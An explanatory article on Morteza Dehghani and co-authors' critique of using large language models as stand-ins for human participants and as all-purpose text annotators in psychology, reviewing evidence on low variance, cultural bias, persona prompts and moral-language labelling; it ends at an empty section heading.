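# Morteza Dehghani on the perils and opportunities of large language models in psychology

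## What did Dehghani and his co-authors warn against?

Morteza Dehghani is a professor of psychology and computer science at the University of Southern California (USC), where he heads the Morality and Language Lab. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Northwestern University in 2009 and stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher in psychology, according to his faculty page, USC Dornsife's *Morteza Dehghani*. His early work included MoralDM, a computer model of moral decision-making. He and his students later developed ways to detect moral values in large bodies of text and published a collection of 35,000 tweets labeled for moral sentiment.

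In July 2024 Dehghani and eight co-authors published *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* in PNAS Nexus (Abdurahman, Atari et al., 2024). They argued that psychologists were adopting large language models in a hurry and often without good reason. Some were using the models in place of the people they study, and others as a universal tool for analysing text. Dehghani is the last author, and no part of the argument is credited to him alone. Suhaib Abdurahman and Mohammad Atari, the first two authors, contributed equally, and Atari is the corresponding author.

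### Language models and narrow samples

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM to a die with billions of sides. Each side bears a word that could follow the text so far, and more probable words take up more sides. The program rolls the die, adds the word to the text and rolls again until a stop signal comes up. Developers usually train the model further so that it answers questions as an assistant would. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, is the best-known example.

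Researchers can give a questionnaire to an LLM almost as easily as to a person. The prompt describes the person to imitate (an American woman over 40, say), presents a story or other stimulus, and then lists the questions. Collecting the answers takes little time or money and raises fewer privacy problems than collecting human data. An LLM that answers this way is a simulated participant, and researchers call a set of them a silicon sample.

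Psychologists worried about who was in their samples long before they could use language models to simulate participants. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, coined the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. They drew on a survey of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. In those journals, 68% of the people studied came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which held only 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

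That would matter less if people everywhere responded alike. Henrich and colleagues reviewed processes that researchers had mostly assumed were universal, such as visual perception, fairness and reasoning. They found that populations differed even in these, and that WEIRD people were often the outliers. For example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, varied in strength across the societies that researchers tested in the 1960s. The three authors argued that nobody could tell what is universal from what is local by studying one unusual group, but they did not conclude that humans have little in common.

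This history explains much of the alarm in the 2024 article. Developers had trained models like GPT mainly on English text by WEIRD writers. The acronym had been used to push psychologists away from convenient Western samples, and Abdurahman and colleagues thought switching to LLM output would be a step back towards such samples.

### The six moral foundations

Much of the group's own evidence concerns moral values and rests on moral foundations theory. According to this theory, cultures build their moralities on a small set of widely available intuitions, which they weight differently. Its founders began with five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality. Critics had objected that the theory left out concern for equality. Equality and proportionality are also not opposite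 ends of one scale, since a person can believe that rewards should follow merit and still want to reduce inequality.

| Foundation | What the intuitions concern |
|---|---|
| Care | Sparing others physical and emotional harm |
| Equality | Treating people equally and giving them equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewarding people according to merit or contribution |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others |
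| Authority | Deferring to legitimate authorities and defending tradition |
| Purity | Avoiding contamination of body or spirit |

Dehghani was also the last author of that paper, and Atari was the first. It introduced a new survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2), and its largest study drew on 3,902 people in 19 populations. The researchers wrote the items for use in several cultures because the older questionnaire had worked poorly across cultures. In one comparison, raw scores from Iran and the United States could not be compared because the two populations answered the items differently.

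Part of the later dispute depends on the idea of a nomological network, which that comparison also illustrates. Psychologists use the term for a pattern of correlations among related traits, and they expect a valid measure to reproduce the pattern already established for a population. Among Americans, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity another, with no connection between the two. Among Iranians, the concerns were much more densely connected. Using the new questionnaire, Atari and colleagues found that the network of the six foundations varied from culture to culture.

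### The proposal to replace participants

Dehghani's group set out to answer *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, an article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues that appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in July 2023. Dillion and her colleagues took moral scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server or stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, 16 scenarios to condition it on the task, then had it rate 464 others from very immoral to very moral. They also checked whether it had simply memorized the material.

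Its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In one of the five datasets, the correlation was above 0.93 for each gender and age group. Kurt Gray, the psychologist who led the work, had expected experiments to be off limits for a machine. He told the news site Axios in *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) that the result made him wonder whether researchers who could get human answers from GPT still needed to ask humans.

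Dillion and colleagues were more cautious in the article than in its title. They called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments might be unusually easy to predict because they depend so heavily on plain features of a story, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but the model did not, and it rated the killing of enemies in war more harshly than people did.

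They admitted broader limits too:

- LLMs are likely to be most accurate about Western English speakers, and cannot model people whose cultures are missing from the training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania.
- Even within the United States, most models fail to capture people over 65 and the highly religious.
- Any one model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to collapse many opinions into the most common one.
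- Models are poorly suited to studies of behaviour, such as littering or the movement of crowds.

They thought models would probably never fully replace human participants. They recommended modest uses: trying out half-formed hypotheses, piloting survey questions, and adding a check on results after people had supplied the data.

The point about a single participant deserves more weight than the headline correlation, which compared averages. Suppose half of a sample rates an act +4 and the other half −4. The average is 0, so a model that answers 0 every time matches it exactly but captures none of the disagreement. A correlation of 0.95 across hundreds of scenarios is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could rank acts roughly as its human raters did on average, but it doesn't show how those raters differed from one another.

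Philosophers had objected before Dehghani's group did. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Long, Laskowski and their co-authors (2024) argued that moral psychology cannot do without human subjects. Schröder and colleagues restate one of their arguments as a dilemma. Even if a model imitates people in almost every case, it may fail in the next one, so a careful researcher must check the simulation against human data, and a researcher who has those data could have used them from the start. The argument is strongest where each new study needs its own full check, and weaker if a small human sample can validate a much larger simulated one.

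### GPTology and the dead salmon

Abdurahman and colleagues warned against what they mockingly called GPTology, the hurried and unjustified application of LLMs. They meant the use of models both as replacements for human participants and as a one-size-fits-all method for analysing text, for instance to detect emotions or moral values in social media posts. Ong (2024) had already used the word differently in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, as the label for one of three styles of research on LLMs and cognition.

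They cited functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, as a precedent. When fMRI was new, some researchers used it carelessly and reported brain responses that were statistically significant but meaningless. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed how easily this could happen. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling.

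A scanner divides the space it images into thousands of small volumes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately for activity. In the salmon, 16 of 8,064 voxels tested as active, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. The threshold allowed one false positive per thousand tests, so noise alone would produce about eight if the voxels were independent. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for running so many tests, no active voxels remained, even at a relaxed threshold.

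The comparison is fair as a warning about haste, but the two problems are different. The salmon scan involved a statistical error with a known remedy, which the common software packages already contained. An LLM may answer a survey without any calculation error, but it is doubtful whether its answers measure anything about people, and no standard correction exists for that. Both problems do call for a control case. Researchers could recognize the error in the salmon scan only because they knew the salmon was dead, and for a simulated sample, the control has to be answers from real people.

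Based on this history, the group called on researchers to ask whether and why they should use a new technology, as well as how. They credited this idea to the psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri. Cheap and easy access to ChatGPT made it easy to skip the first two questions.

### Four reasons against replacement

Abdurahman and colleagues gave four reasons for keeping human participants. Simulated samples would deprive psychology of the cultural and linguistic diversity it needs to get beyond WEIRD populations. LLMs' answers often vary too little, clustering much more tightly around the average than people's answers do. The correlations among a model's answers do not appear to reproduce nomological networks that earlier research established in humans. Reliance on LLMs may also lead to a scientific monoculture, in which researchers use fewer methods, become more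 vulnerable to errors and believe they understand more than they do.

To support its claims about variance and networks, the group gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 a thousand times and compared the answers with those of the 19 human populations. The network test was aimed at Dillion and colleagues, who had themselves suggested checking whether a model's answers behave as expected within a nomological network.

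On much of the rest, the two sides agreed more than their titles suggest. The 2023 article had already conceded the Western slant and the lack of variation, as Dehghani's group acknowledged. They were less generous in quoting its statement that silicon sampling "allows researchers to simulate a diverse population of participants". They called this premature but left out the rest of the sentence, which warns that mismatches with particular groups can persist.

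The four reasons also differ in how long they can last. Cultural bias, low variance and a distorted network are faults of particular models, and better models or prompting could reduce them. Dehghani and his co-authors limited their caution to LLMs "at least in their current state" and wrote that new models might resolve all of their concerns. But the worry about monoculture is about scientists, and more convincing simulations would, if anything, make the problem worse, since researchers would have less reason to recruit human participants.

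The group's second target was all-purpose text analysis. They argued that smaller models trained for the task, and sometimes simple word-counting dictionaries, could label text better than ChatGPT working from instructions alone. They also objected to both targets because companies keep changing their models. At the time, OpenAI withdrew old versions within three months to a year, so a psychologist who repeated a published study with the same prompt might be using a different model. The group recommended open models, which researchers can store and share, but warned that an open model can still be a black box.

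### What the authors accept

Abdurahman and colleagues wrote that they did not "uniformly cast doubt" on the usefulness of LLMs, and they accepted three roles for them in psychology, including as research aids and as objects of study. Researchers can use an LLM to label text, for example, if they first check its labels against a small set labelled by people. The group also called it exciting to try human psychological tests on AI systems, as long as nobody exaggerates the results.

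The third role is simulator, and here the group came closest to the position they were criticizing. They compared LLMs with agent-based models, computer simulations in which a researcher writes down the environment, the agents and the rules by which they interact. Because the rules are explicit, the researcher can trace an outcome back to its causes. Researchers can't inspect an LLM's workings in this way, and its answers often differ from those of real people. The group still saw promise in LLM simulations if further work validated them, particularly where studies with human participants are impractical.

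Dehghani and his co-authors also advised researchers who use LLM output as a proxy for a human sample to check the model for biases that bear on the task. That advice fits poorly with their section's unqualified heading, "LLMs should not replace human participants". Their reasoning supports a conditional rule, that a simulated sample may stand in for people only to the extent that someone has shown it answers as they do for that task and that population.

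## Can a language model stand in for human participants?

### A thousand runs of one questionnaire

Abdurahman and colleagues chose the MFQ-2 for their thousand runs of GPT-3.5 partly because the questionnaire was so new that its items were unlikely to be in the training data. This made it unlikely that the model would reproduce memorized answers.

The main result is that GPT-3.5's answers varied much less than those of the 3,902 people in the original MFQ-2 study, even with the model's settings at maximum variability. Variance, which measures spread around the average in squared units, was 43 to 121 times larger for people, depending on the moral foundation. Their standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the answers, was therefore roughly 7 to 11 times larger.

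The group also compared the correlations among the six foundations and the partial correlations, which relate two foundations while holding the other four constant. Both differed substantially between GPT-3.5 and the human sample.

The mix of 19 populations in the human sample can't fully explain why people's answers varied more than ChatGPT's. The researchers also tested ChatGPT on six other questionnaires, covering personality, thinking style and political attitudes, among other things. On a scale of right-wing authoritarianism that 1,020 people had completed, ChatGPT's answers varied less than those of every demographic group the researchers examined. Its average score was about a third to a half of a standard deviation lower than that of men, white participants and 18- to 24-year-olds, but higher than that of liberals.

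An earlier study, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (2024), found even less variety. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu ran 14 published psychology studies on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a key question. When asked about its politics, the model gave the most conservative answer in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and a moderate one in the other four. Park and his co-authors named this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to matters of opinion as if they had a right answer. Park also worked on the 2024 article with Dehghani.

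Such uniformity can distort the size of an effect even when the model gets its direction right. In one of the 14 studies, people judge a relatively expensive gift from a cheap category to be more generous than a cheap gift from an expensive category. The effect was 0.78 standard deviations in a large human replication and 9.25 in GPT-3.5's answers. This kind of effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, so a very small spread can make an ordinary difference look enormous.

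### Why repeated runs are not a sample of people

A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of word i, the probability of choosing it is:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible words. T is the temperature, which the researcher can usually set. When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the word with the highest score, while a high temperature gives the other words a better chance.

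Suppose a model is answering a survey item, and only three answers have a realistic chance. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 95% | 77% |
| 5 | 3 | 5% | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 6% |
| **Variance of the answers** | | **0.05** | **0.22** |

Every run starts from the same three scores, so a thousand runs give a more precise estimate of the 95% but don't add anyone with a different opinion. Abdurahman and colleagues compare the procedure to asking one participant the same question repeatedly. The spread of the answers measures the uncertainty in a single model's answer.

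Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Doubling it in the example more than quadruples the variance, although the model itself is unchanged. At a very high temperature, the three answers would become equally likely and the variance would reach 0.67, but the answers would be random. A researcher could therefore match the human variance exactly and still learn nothing about why people disagree.

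The same problem affects the comparison of correlations. A nomological network describes differences between people, such as a tendency for those who value loyalty to also value authority. Correlations across repeated runs show only how random variation in one answer relates to random variation in another, so it would be surprising if they reproduced the human network.

The experiment is thus good evidence against treating repeated runs of one prompt as a sample of people. It says much less about simulated participants in general, because it used an old model and did not ask it to answer as different people. Dillion and colleagues had already conceded that one model can act as only one participant. Someone who wanted to defend silicon samples would use persona prompts, which describe a different person to imitate each time. A persona can change the scores themselves, so the variance of the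 whole sample has two parts:

total variance = average variance within personas + variance between the personas' averages

The second part could, in principle, reflect real disagreement between people, but the thousand runs of GPT-3.5 cannot show whether it does.

### Do persona prompts solve the problem?

Argyle and colleagues made an influential case for this approach in 2023, using GPT-3 to simulate different types of participants. According to Münker's *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), they claimed that a suitably prompted model can accurately reproduce the distribution of answers in various human subgroups. If so, a researcher could match a real sample's demographics by running one persona for each participant.

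The most detailed evidence against persona prompts comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. They then asked four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) to answer as members of the same groups. Both people and models answered nine open-ended questions, whereas most earlier studies had used multiple-choice questions.

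Wang and colleagues also asked people outside each group to imitate its members, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to the members' own answers. When asked what life is like for a member of the group, the four models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for a person with impaired vision, and in 23 of 24 for a white person. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The researchers think the models resemble outsiders because text that names a group is often written about its members and not by them. They found no such effect in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers.

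Their second finding is flattening, meaning that the models' answers for a group vary less than its members' answers do. They attribute this to the training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. This explanation is less convincing than the measurements, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. It doesn't by itself favour one common answer over a realistic mixture. Later training to please human raters is another possible cause.

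Two changes reduced the problems but did not eliminate them. Giving the model a name associated with a group, such as Darnell Pierre, brought its answers closer to those of group members, and raising the temperature made them more varied. Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same faults if developers train them the same way, but make no claim about models trained differently, such as on text linked to its authors' identities.

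Münker tried persona prompts on the MFQ-2 itself. He asked open-weight models, which anyone can download, to answer it 50 times for each of the 19 populations in the original study. They included small and large versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models. The country made a statistically significant difference to the small Mistral model's answers on only 2 of the 36 items, but to the small Qwen model's answers on 34. Even when a model's answers differ between countries, the differences may not match those between the human populations, and larger models were not consistently closer to the human averages. The study is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' because it misnames some of the questionnaire's foundations.

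### Which people do the answers resemble?

Even with the right variance, a simulated sample could have the wrong average. Two studies of cultural bias are relevant to this problem. Dehghani is not an author of either, but his co-author Atari worked on both.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave GPT questions from the World Values Survey and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The survey had interviewed 94,278 people in 65 nations about topics such as religion, trust, family and politics. For each nation, the researchers calculated how closely GPT's answers tracked the national averages across 262 variables. In the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, this similarity correlated with that distance at −0.70, so GPT resembled people less the more their culture differed from American culture. Its answers were closest to those from the United States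 and Uruguay, and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan.

Atari and colleagues found a similar slant in a test of thinking style. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because the two are used together. Across 20 such sets of words, GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

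These tests show whose answers GPT resembles by default, but not how well it can reproduce other people's values when prompted to. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. The full study appeared in PNAS. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate statements about the six moral foundations, and ran similar tests on Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

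The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries, such as Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To check whether using English caused the errors, the team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in local languages, including Arabic and Urdu, and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated non-Western values. The team found the same pattern using a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The main survey took place online, however, so its participants may be more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries.

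Zewail concludes, in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, that social scientists should not replace human participants with LLMs. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the test, because estimating a national average is a different task from answering as oneself or as one member of a population. People are often bad at estimating averages too, and Atari points out that liberals and conservatives misjudge each other's values. Still, if a model is wrong about the average Moroccan, a researcher has good reason to distrust its simulated Moroccans until someone has checked them against real ones.

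Other recent studies suggest that models newer than the early GPT models still have a Western slant. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with two international surveys. The best models tracked the survey answers closely, but agreement was consistently higher for Western regions. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a multilingual model moral questions in several languages. Its answers changed with the language but still fitted the values of WEIRD countries best.

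### The strongest evidence for simulation

The best case for simulated participants comes from predicting the results of experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in each condition, then predicted each effect by subtracting one condition's average simulated response from another's.

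*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered a slightly different set of 476 effects. It reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects, which equalled or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. GPT-4 can't have memorized all of the answers, since many of the studies came out after its training data ended.

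This is a much harder test than matching ratings of familiar moral scenarios, and the result is impressive. The result is also compatible with most of the criticisms above. An experimental effect is a difference between averages, so a model can predict it well without reproducing the disagreement among participants within each condition. All the participants were American, and the studies of cultural bias suggest that models should perform best on Americans.

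A second approach is to train models on human choices. Schröder and colleagues describe one such model, Centaur, which Binz and colleagues released in 2025. Binz's team built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, and wrote that it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, did something similar with 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. They judged their model on how well it matched the whole distribution of human answers, which addresses the complaint about variance. In studies left out of its training, its predictions were 26% closer to the human distributions than those of Qwen2.5-14B, the model they started from, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. These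 gains are relative and don't establish that the simulated answers are good enough to replace real ones. The researchers propose using such models to screen hypotheses.

### When the averages match and the patterns do not

To test Centaur, Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the moral scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words. For instance, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. The researchers collected ratings from 374 Americans and four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur.

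On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 or more. On the altered scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.61 for Centaur and 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini. People's average rating of the prisoner campaign dropped from 2.6 to −1.35 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's dropped only from 3.86 to 3.81. Centaur did about as well as the Llama model it was built from, so training on 10 million human responses made little difference here. Some of the altered scenarios were bizarre (one involved helping a neighbour to paint his dog), and people disagreed widely about them. The failure on unusual material matters because psychologists often need to study situations that nobody has studied before.

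A model may also judge an act as people do but attribute it to different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is committing billing fraud. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, the authorities or a newspaper. Two human samples, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales. Five models (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B) rated them too, using personas that matched the human samples in age, gender and student status.

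The table shows how the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| Rating | Change in people | Change in the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
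| Wanted to harm others | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Models and people agreed that reporting the fraud reflects well on the physician. Every model also took it as a sign of a greater wish to help others, but people did not, and they suspected more hostility. People who saw hostile motives thought worse of the physician's character, and this link between ratings was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This is a better test of a nomological network than the one on GPT-3.5 because it used newer models and personas, though it covers only one story.

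Larger comparisons had similar results. According to Wu and Dreher, Cui and colleagues (2025) found across 156 experiments that models reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, and that they often exaggerated effect sizes. Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models with seven major social surveys and again found that the models' answers varied too little.

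The newest models in these tests show a similar pattern of motives. In October 2026, Wu and Shi gave the same story, with personas, to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 (*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*). When the physician reported the fraud, all four models rated the wish to help others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and hostility 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. The study compared average ratings, so it doesn't show whether these models' ratings also vary too little from persona to persona.

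Wu and Shi then looked for the cause in Gemma 4 12B, a smaller Google model whose internal activity researchers can inspect. They trained probes, simple statistical tools that detect a particular motive in that activity, and compared the probe readings with the model's ratings. For hostility and self-interest, the readings matched the ratings. The probes found little sign of suspicion, so the model was not hiding one. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the probe readings.

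Researchers may be able to correct exaggerated virtue in simulated answers by calibrating the ratings against human data. Wu and Shi argue that missing suspicion needs a different remedy, because the signal is already weak inside the model. Gemma readily named hostile motives when the story gave the whistleblower a grudge. In a similar story without that hint, it named them in at most 1% of its free-text answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's.

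## Where can language models still help psychologists?

Labelling text is a safer job for an LLM than answering surveys in place of people, because a researcher can check its labels against those of human coders. Psychologists may label text to measure how angry news headlines are, for example, or how often people appeal to loyalty when they argue about politics online. Human coders are slow and expensive, but psychologists disagree about how much preparation an LLM needs before it can do their work.

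### Three ways to use a model

In zero-shot use, the researcher gives the model only instructions, such as a definition of loyalty and a request to answer 1 if a comment expresses it and 0 if not. A few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples. Neither method changes the model. Fine-tuning changes it through further training on texts that people have already labelled, which takes more data and skill.

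Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is a poor measure of success when the thing to be found is rare. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are right) with recall (the share of the right posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts express purity. A model flags 100 posts, and 20 of those do express it. Precision is 20/100 = 0.20, recall is 20/50 = 0.40, and F1 is about 0.27. The model's accuracy is 89%, mostly because it correctly left 870 posts unflagged. A program that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate, with an F1 of zero.

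### GPT-3.5 against a word counter and a smaller model

Abdurahman and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 2,983 social media posts contained moral language and, if so, what type. They compared its labels with those of trained human raters. They also tested two simpler tools: BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, which they fine-tuned on separate posts, and Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words from dictionary categories.

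| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.22 |
| LIWC | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.32 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.53 |

GPT-3.5 ranked both first and last at labelling individual posts, depending on how it was used. With instructions alone, it called far too many posts moral, and its odds of doing so were about 13 times those of the human raters. With a few examples, it called too many posts nonmoral, at nearly twice the raters' odds. It labelled posts best when fine-tuned, but BERT came closest to the human raters on how common each moral foundation was. A researcher who only wants to know how often people appeal to purity might therefore prefer BERT.

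Even 0.53 is a modest score, partly because people disagree about moral language too. The article's main text doesn't name the source of the posts, but the details fit a collection that Dehghani's group described in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022). It contains 16,123 Reddit comments, each labelled by at least three of five trained annotators. The group encouraged the annotators to be consistent but not to suppress their own beliefs to reach agreement. In an updated version of the paper, Trager and colleagues tested two small, newer LLMs, Llama3-8B and Ministral-8B. Both scored lower than fine-tuned BERT, so the success of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 may not extend to every LLM.

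### Is GPT an all-purpose tool?

Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) make the main case for zero-shot labelling, in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*. Dehghani's group was responding to a 2023 draft of this paper. Rathje's team tested three versions of GPT on 15 datasets containing about 48,000 tweets, headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages. They used simple prompts and no training data.

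GPT was much better than word counting at detecting emotion. On 213 news headlines, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of sentiment and four emotions correlated with people's ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 for dictionary methods. But GPT did worse than models trained for the task. Across 14 comparisons, the best GPT version had an average F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.74 for the best trained models. GPT-4 had more trouble detecting moral foundations. Its F1 was 0.53 for care but only 0.19 for purity and 0.17 for proportionality, even though its accuracy was at least 90% for every foundation.

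Rathje and colleagues concluded that GPT and later LLMs might soon replace existing methods, since they need no training data and little coding. Abdurahman and colleagues instead emphasized that small fine-tuned models had outperformed GPT in most of the same comparisons. They noted that GPT-4 even did worse on English sentiment than a model that predates the design behind today's LLMs. That example is true but selective, because the older GPT-3.5 Turbo narrowly beat the same model.

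Rathje and his co-authors objected that fine-tuned models do well only on the kind of text they were trained on. They took a BERT model that had been trained on tweets and applied it to Reddit comments, where GPT did better on several moral foundations. Dehghani's group replied that BERT still had the higher average on a dataset it had not been trained on. On that dataset, BERT beat GPT-4 on two of four foundations and GPT-4 Turbo on three.

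A later test shows how much the training data matters. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on either Reddit comments or tweets, then tested each version on both. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five original moral foundations.

| Model | Reddit comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same platform | 0.58 | 0.74 |
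| DeBERTa, trained on the other platform | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini, simple prompt | 0.33 | 0.43 |

About 70% of DeBERTa's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 disappeared when its training posts came from the other platform. This supports the objection about similar posts, although DeBERTa stayed slightly ahead. DeBERTa also had an advantage unrelated to training. It gives each post a probability, so the researchers could choose the cut-off for counting a post as moral, whereas the LLMs gave only a yes or no.

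A psychologist's choice of method depends mainly on whether suitable labelled text exists. Someone studying English tweets about politics can probably find some and should fine-tune a model on it. For a new concept, or a language that few researchers study, there may be nothing to train on. Abdurahman and colleagues accept zero-shot and few-shot labelling in such cases.

### Whose labels count as correct?

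These scores also depend on how researchers combine annotators' conflicting labels into one right answer. Skórski and Landowska counted a foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 57% of the Reddit comments about authority.

In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), the same two researchers instead used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 17% of the comments about authority. The study covered more than 100,000 texts and nearly 700 annotators. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, the LLMs missed 19% of moral content and people missed 53%, but the LLMs raised more false alarms (16% against 10%).

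That is a large improvement on GPT-3.5's performance, but it doesn't show that LLMs are better judges of morality than people. Each LLM counted as one more annotator, so its labels affected which answers counted as correct. The Reddit ranking compared each LLM with only six people. The study also didn't include a fine-tuned model, so it cannot settle the dispute with Rathje and colleagues. Newer models didn't always do better, either. GPT-5 mini ranked near the middle of the news article annotators on authority, loyalty and sanctity (another name for purity).

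A model may have the relevant concepts even if its zero-shot labels are poor. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), including Abdurahman, looked inside 14 open models. They found that the models distinguish the moral foundations in a way that matches human judgments, and that this structure emerges during the first stage of training, on ordinary text. Such a model could still label posts badly if it separates moral from nonmoral language differently than the annotators do.

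The 2024 article also reports that GPT-3.5 agreed more with annotators who were younger, more agreeable or more individualistic, and less with those who were conservative or collectivist. Its odds of agreement were 97% lower for annotators who cared more about equality. Yet a few sentences later, Abdurahman and colleagues write of its agreement with "proportionality and equality endorsing annotators" and link this to ChatGPT's left-libertarian leaning. This contradicts the earlier figure, and the main text doesn't show which is right.

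These estimates are also hard to trust because, if the posts came from the Reddit collection, about five people labelled most of them. That is too few to separate the effect of valuing equality from those of age, politics and personality. Some of the estimates are implausibly large, such as 31,159% higher odds of agreement for annotators who put more weight on care.

### Scoring text against a questionnaire

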